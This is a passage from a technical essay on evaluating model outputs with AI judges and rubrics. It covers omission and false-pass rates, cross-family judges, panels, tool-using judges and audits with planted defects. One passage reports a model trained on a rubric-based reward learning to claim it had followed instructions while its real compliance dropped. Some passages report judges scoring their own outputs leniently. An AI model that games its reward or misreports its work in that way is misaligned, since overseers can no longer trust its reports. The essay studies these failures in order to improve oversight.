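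*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course and is one of the better examples of successful self-critique. It trains a model to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. The model attempts each question eight times, and a copy of the model listens to the recording and compares the reasoning in pairs. The copy stays fixed for 200 steps. The current model then replaces it, but only if the current model's accuracy on a batch of training questions is at least as high as the copy's.

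With self-critique, the model scored 76.1% on the main benchmark, compared with 74.6% when trained on the answer key alone and 75.1% with a frozen outside judge. Replacing the copy every 50 steps gave 74.6%, and replacing it every 1,000 steps gave 75.1%. These results fit the idea that a judge should change, but not too often. However, the benchmark has only about 1,000 questions and each setup was trained only once, so differences of about one point could easily be chance. Self-critique also beat the answer key alone on three other benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.1 points, which is stronger evidence that it helps.

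The answer key is the main outside check, and the weights in the reward keep self-critique from overriding it. A correct answer earns one point, and self-critique can add at most one more. A wrong answer with the most convincing reasoning can therefore at best tie with a correct answer whose reasoning lost every comparison. Self-critique mostly determines which of several correct answers to reward, so a mistake by the critic does limited damage. Open-ended tasks, where developers most need rubrics, usually have no answer key.

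## Which separations reduce undetected failure

A new judge lowers the false-pass rate $s$, and a new criteria writer lowers the omission rate $m$. In the earlier invented example, one model held all three roles with $m = 0.5$ and $s = 0.4$, and 70 of 100 defects passed. Suppose a developer can bring in an outside criteria writer that lowers $m$ to 0.3, an outside judge that lowers $s$ to 0.2, or both.

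| Criteria writer | Judge | Omissions | False passes | Total passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Original | Outside | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Outside | Original | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Outside | Outside | 30 | 14 | 44 |

A new judge that keeps to the old rubric can't add missing criteria, so all 50 omissions remain. With an outside writer and the original judge, false passes rise from 20 to 28 because the new rubric covers 20 more defects and the judge misses 40% of those too. The new judge alone reduces undetected defects by 10 and the outside writer alone by 12. Making both changes reduces them by 26, more than the two separate reductions combined, because the new judge catches more of the defects that the new criteria cover than the original judge does.

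Reducing $m$ by one percentage point lowers the total by $1-s$ points, and reducing $s$ by one point lowers it by $1-m$ points. If a developer can reduce either rate by the same amount, it makes sense to start with the higher one.

### A new criteria writer under the same judge

The table is based on the assumption that new criteria are as easy to judge as old ones. If the original judge missed 70% of the 20 newly covered defects, using an outside writer would leave 64 defects undetected, not 58.

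Some evidence suggests that judges pay too little attention to the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and kept the responses the same. A judge that follows the criteria should then reverse its verdicts, but the judges did so in only 17% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, so the result may exaggerate the problem. A developer who obtains a better rubric should still check that the judge's verdicts change with it.

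*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports a test that changed only the criteria writer. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs of images, and it agreed with people's preferences 75.9% of the time without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with GPT-5's, and 79.2% with its own. Gemini's own rubrics helped more than GPT-5's, which is the opposite of what we should see if sharing a model between writer and judge were the main problem. The differences are small, and agreement on preferences doesn't measure what each rubric left out, but the result doesn't support the idea that another company's model will automatically write a better rubric. Human-written rubrics made a far larger difference in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

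A better rubric may also reduce a judge's bias. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), judges scored sections of research papers written by human experts and by a model, Muse Spark 1.1. With one set of rubrics, on held-out examples, GPT-5.6 scored the experts 1.79 points higher than Muse Spark, while Muse Spark scored them only 1.35 points higher than itself. With rubrics based on the experts' text, the gaps were 2.49 and 2.51 points, so Muse Spark no longer appeared more lenient toward itself. On the training examples, however, the gaps still differed, at 2.57 and 1.99 points, so this is only weak evidence that a good rubric can replace an outside judge.

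### When another model checks the answer

The largest experiment on the judge's model family doesn't use rubrics, so its results concern only $s$. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine datasets covering maths, science, social science, common sense, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and logic puzzles. They then reasoned step by step before judging their own and one another's answers as correct or incorrect.

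Lu and colleagues measured how much a judge would help if the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. They call this the *verifier gain*:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,s} - a$$

Here $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $s$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The fraction is the accuracy of the accepted answers. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy among accepted answers is 77%, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 80% of them, the gain is only 3 points. Lu and colleagues ran the procedure on 144 solver-judge pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the formula predicted the improvements well.

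Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged other models in their family, and generally largest across families. Models that were more accurate at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training the Qwen3 models to reason raised their average accuracy by 35 points, but they then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking. They became substantially better at judging other families.

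One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model has few easy mistakes left to catch. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The comparison also mixes solvers of different strengths. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, but many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker. A solver that is already 95% accurate can gain at most 5 points. In the example above, it would gain only 2.7 points from the judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers, even though that judge is no more lenient. This limit on gains can't explain why the false-pass rate itself rises, but harder mistakes could, because a strong solver's remaining errors are difficult for any judge to spot. The results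 therefore support the claim that stronger models become worse at checking themselves, but they don't show how much better an outside judge would do on the same errors.

Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solution text resembled their own, even when the solver came from another family. Some of this could reflect ability, since Goel and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. The experiment also counts its four DeepSeek models as a separate family, although all four are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. This probably makes the benefit of a truly separate family look smaller than it is.

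Checking helped most in maths and logic, where a judge can test a proposed solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid, more easily than it can find one. An outside judge will probably help less on factual questions, because it can't easily check a claim about history, for example, unless it already knows the answer or can look it up.

### Panels of judges

A developer who doesn't know which outside judge to trust can use several. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this with a panel of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer. On one dataset, the panel's agreement with people was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as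 GPT-4.

Much of the improvement over GPT-4 came from choosing a better judge, since Haiku alone scored 0.749. GPT-4 reached 0.725 when prompted not to overthink the comparison. The panel had a clearer advantage in bias. On one of the datasets, each judge model received its most inflated score from itself. The panel's errors varied less across the evaluated models than GPT-3.5's, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1.

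Later studies are less encouraging. Kohli's panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent judges and did no better than its best member. On one dataset, the panel was 77.7% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was 84.2%. More complicated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. However, Kohli identified the best judge using the correct labels, which a developer choosing a judge for a new task may not have.

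Adding more models hardly helps. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) counted each verdict as right or wrong and found that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes. Changing which judges were on the panel worked better. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced up to two, ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and considerably more diverse in their errors. A mediocre judge with different errors can therefore improve a panel more than another good judge that repeats the others' mistakes, but finding one requires a set of items with known labels.

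A panel's voting rule may matter as much as its membership. Suppose three judges with independent errors each miss 40% of the defects that the rubric covers, and each wrongly fails 5% of sound outputs. A majority vote misses 35% of the covered defects. If one judge's vote is enough to fail an output, the panel misses only 6%, but it fails 14% of sound outputs, compared with less than 1% under majority vote. Majority voting is a poor choice when a missed defect does much more harm than a false alarm.

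Correlated errors reduce this benefit. If two such judges have an error correlation of 0.25, the joint error formula gives a shared miss rate of 22% instead of 16%. In the table at the start of this section, using them with the original rubric would leave 61 defects, about as many as one better judge would leave. Adding more judges would not catch the defects that the rubric omits.

### A different kind of judge with the same errors

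A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes. Small language models from three companies repeated nearly all the most confident errors of Jev, the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. Stronger models from the same companies repeated them 95% of the time.

This limits a common arrangement called a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Jev costs far less than a language model, so a cascade that starts with it saves a lot of money. The cascade can also improve accuracy, but only if the cheap judge is right in some cases where the expensive one is wrong. Cascades that passed cases from Jev to a small language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct labels to set the confidence threshold. Panels that took the median verdict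 did no better than the best single judge.

A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, is an exception. On essays by people learning English, its scores matched the human ratings 51% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another. Scores from Jev and the small language models matched them 13% to 30% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain the difference. Some judges do make different errors, but neither the developer nor the type of model was enough to predict which judges would.

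### Agreement on surface features

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that judges from different companies may agree because they respond to the same superficial features, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. Developers often treat such agreement as a sign that the judges are right. In one example, a model wrote an investor presentation for a company selling school tutoring in China. Model judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its format and growth projections, but none pointed out that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021.

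Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant knowledge about the task, consider its own likely biases, and write a rubric before scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus now mentioned the ban and gave the presentation 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave it 9.9 and credited it with turning the policy into an advantage. Evidently, a judge that recalls a fact won't necessarily apply it.

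The experiment covered 100 writing tasks and texts from 32 models. The three judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72. A panel can therefore be good enough for choosing between models but much less reliable for deciding whether a particular output is safe to use.

Song and colleagues also measured how much of the agreement came from using the same rubric. For texts by two of the models, judges that wrote their own rubrics agreed little, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. When the researchers gave the judges five shared headings, such as "Style" and "Structure", but let each write its own criteria under them, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70.

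Song and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that much of the original agreement was an illusion. They had no human scores to show which method was more accurate. Judges that write different rubrics also measure different things, so some disagreement is to be expected even if every judge is competent. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement as evidence that the criteria are complete. If a shared rubric has no item on legality, three judges can apply it perfectly and all pass an illegal business plan.

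### Changing what the judge can check

Since judges from different companies often share errors, a developer may gain more by giving the judge new information than by using a judge from another company. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system called ReVeR that does this. One small model writes a rubric from the user's request without seeing any answers. Another judges each answer separately and can run Python code to check it.

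Comparing sample answers won't suggest a criterion for a warning that every sample omits. Writing the rubric from the request alone avoids this problem. ReVeR's criteria are either hard rules, which an answer must satisfy, or principles, which it can satisfy to some degree. An answer that satisfies more hard rules always scores higher, regardless of how well either answer satisfies the principles.

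In one example, a user asks for advice on choosing a college and requires the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times in the answer. One answer has 16 p's and the other has 13. ReVeR and a rival system, Rubric-ARM, both wrote the right criterion. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a one-line program and preferred the correct answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the answers and chose the wrong one every time. Rubric-ARM's error was a false pass, because its criterion covered the defect, and ReVeR avoided it by running the program.

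The rubrics improved less. ReVeR recovered 31% of the expert criteria on chat requests from RubricBench and 47% on requests with specific instructions. These figures were 2 to 3 points higher than those of the better of two rival methods. Liu and Wang then trained the criteria writer further, rewarding it for rubrics that led the judge to choose the preferred answer. Average accuracy on preference tests rose by one point, but the share of expert criteria recovered fell to 27% on chat requests and 39% on requests with specific instructions. Many of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. A developer who tracked only the judge's accuracy would have missed this loss.

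Liu and Wang also used several systems' scores to train another model. When Rubric-ARM supplied the reward, the trained model learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. Of its 541 answers on IFEval, 56 explicitly claimed compliance, up from one before training. Meanwhile, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With ReVeR, at most two answers made such claims, and compliance improved. Rubric-ARM's lack of tools can't be the whole cause, because training with a third system that also lacked tools led to only one such claim. Still, a program that counts words is unaffected by what an answer says about its length.

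These gains didn't depend on separating model families. ReVeR's criteria writer and judge both started as Qwen3.5-4B, and the model they helped to train was an older Qwen model. Tools alone weren't enough to produce the gains. With the same procedure, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 57% on the preference tests before Liu and Wang trained it for the two roles and 68% afterwards.

Other experiments show similar benefits from added information. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), model judges looked for errors that researchers had put into 100 programs in COBOL, an old language still used in banking. The judges found 45% to 63% of the errors unaided, and 48% to 74% when given hints from an automatic analysis of the code. Most of the improvement came from errors that the analysis could detect and the judges had missed.

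In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based program detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of model judges detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. If the program and the judges had missed faults independently, together they would have caught about 96%, so they seem to share few errors. Language models judging the same text rarely make errors this close to independent.

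The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults in that experiment, but it passed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. The grader seems not to have checked for this fault at all, since a grader that was generally weak at judging would probably have caught some of the cases. A developer who saw only the 91% figure would have no reason to suspect the omission.

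### An independent but weaker judge

The most capable models come from a few companies, so a developer who rules out the generator's family may have to accept a weaker judge. A developer can weigh this trade-off with the joint error formula. Suppose the generator is wrong 30% of the time. A strong judge from the same family is wrong 20% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the generator's. A weaker judge from outside the family is wrong 35% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1.

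| Judge | Share of the generator's errors missed | Share of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, same family | 44% | 10% |
| Weaker, outside | 42% | 32% |

The outside judge misses almost as many errors and rejects more than three times as many correct answers. This weaker judge would be worth using only if its errors were even less correlated, or if a person could review what it rejects. Some judges are too weak for independence to help. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that a weak judge couldn't distinguish expert human writing from model writing in any of three fields.

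*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes two conditions for choosing a judge. The judge should come from a different family than the generator, and its reasoning level should be at least as high. Reasoning level is a number from 0 to 4 that each development team assigns to the settings a model offers. This is a poor measure of ability, because a small model at its highest setting would meet the second condition for a much better generator at a medium setting. It would be safer to compare how many known defects each candidate judge catches.

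Their case study shows that much can remain uncertain even when a judge meets both conditions. A Claude Opus model wrote reports on racial disparities in sentencing for defence lawyers, and a GPT model scored 30 of them on nine criteria. Three experts scored the same reports. The averages were close, at 0.92 for the judge and 0.88 for the experts, but the scores differed more on some criteria. The judge gave full marks for the reports' use of sample sizes, while the experts gave 0.80. For the explanation of the data's limitations, the judge gave 0.75 and the experts gave 0.96.

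The experts barely agreed with one another (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so they can't settle which scores were right. Komarla and Szymanski took this as a sign that the rubric was ambiguous and did not approve the system for release. They also recorded the reasons for each choice of model, rubric and weight, which makes it easier for a later team to find the source of a mistake.

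*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, has a better way to choose an outside judge. Its researchers picked MiMo-V2.5-Pro because it shares no family with the tested models and caught about as many planted defects as GPT-5. Grok 4.6, from a third family, then judged 201 of the responses again, and no tested model's score changed by more than 0.02. This agreement makes favouritism towards one company's models less likely, although both judges could still miss the same defects.

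### An audit with known defects

A developer can measure $m$ and $s$ directly by planting defects and counting how many pass. The audit needs outputs that experts have confirmed as sound, and a copy of each with one defect added:

1. Have a person who knows the defects read each rubric and record whether any criterion covers the defect.
2. Run the judge on both versions of every output.
3. Count a passing defect as an omission if no criterion covers it, and as a false pass otherwise.
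4. Replace the criteria writer or the judge, but not both, and repeat the test with the same outputs.
5. Have people read a random sample of ordinary outputs that passed.

The sound copies matter because a judge that fails everything would catch every defect. In *EngTrace*, a defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. The researchers planted 60 single-digit changes and 60 conceptual defects, such as a misstated formula. The four judges marked at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors. A single average for both kinds could have hidden this, so a developer should record results by type of defect. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* similarly reports two separate figures, the share of sound outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail.

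Developers should report omissions and false passes as rates as well as counts. In the table at the start of this section, using an outside criteria writer raised false passes from 20 to 28, while the judge's false-pass rate stayed at 40%. A developer who looked only at the count might blame the judge and reject a better rubric.

When two judges review the same defects, only the defects on which their verdicts differ help show which judge catches more. Suppose a new judge catches 15 defects that the old one missed, and misses 5 that the old one caught. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, gives $p = 0.04$. If the split were 12 to 8, the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

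Catching every defect in a small sample is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all $n$ independently chosen defects would be $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 59$. So if the evaluation catches all 59 representative defects, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. If it misses one, the same conclusion requires a sample of 93. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% requires 299 defects and no misses. To test the judge's false-pass rate this way, the developer must use defects that are each covered by a criterion.

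It is hard to make planted defects representative of real ones. Someone has to think of a defect before planting it, and the defects nobody thinks of are the most likely to be missing from the rubric. Planted defects may also be too easy to notice, because a changed number or sentence can conflict with the rest of the answer. A real misunderstanding usually affects the whole answer, so the answer looks consistent.

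Checking planted defects can make this worse. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether each error added to a medical answer was the intended type and could affect the patient's diagnosis or care. Clinicians also reviewed the errors. A developer who relied on the model alone would tend to discard errors that the model didn't recognise as errors, so the audit would not cover the model's own gaps in knowledge.

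The source of the defects can greatly change an audit's result. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 38% of the failures in its own programs, but an audit that used only other models' mistakes would have made it look like an excellent judge of those programs. Developers should therefore include real failures by the generator, such as code that failed hidden tests or answers that users successfully challenged. This sample is still biased because it includes only failures that someone noticed.

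Reading outputs that passed is the only step that can find a defect nobody expected. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the single model passed 970, of which 70 were defective. A random sample of 100 passes would contain about seven defective outputs, but a sample of 20 would contain none about 22% of the time. Readers should start without the rubric, so that they don't look only for the defects it covers.

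Human readers also need enough knowledge and time to find the problem. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by inserting bugs into code and giving it to paid reviewers and to models. The models caught many more of the bugs, although the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Some reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge the code required. Planting a few defects in the human readers' sample would show how much they miss too.
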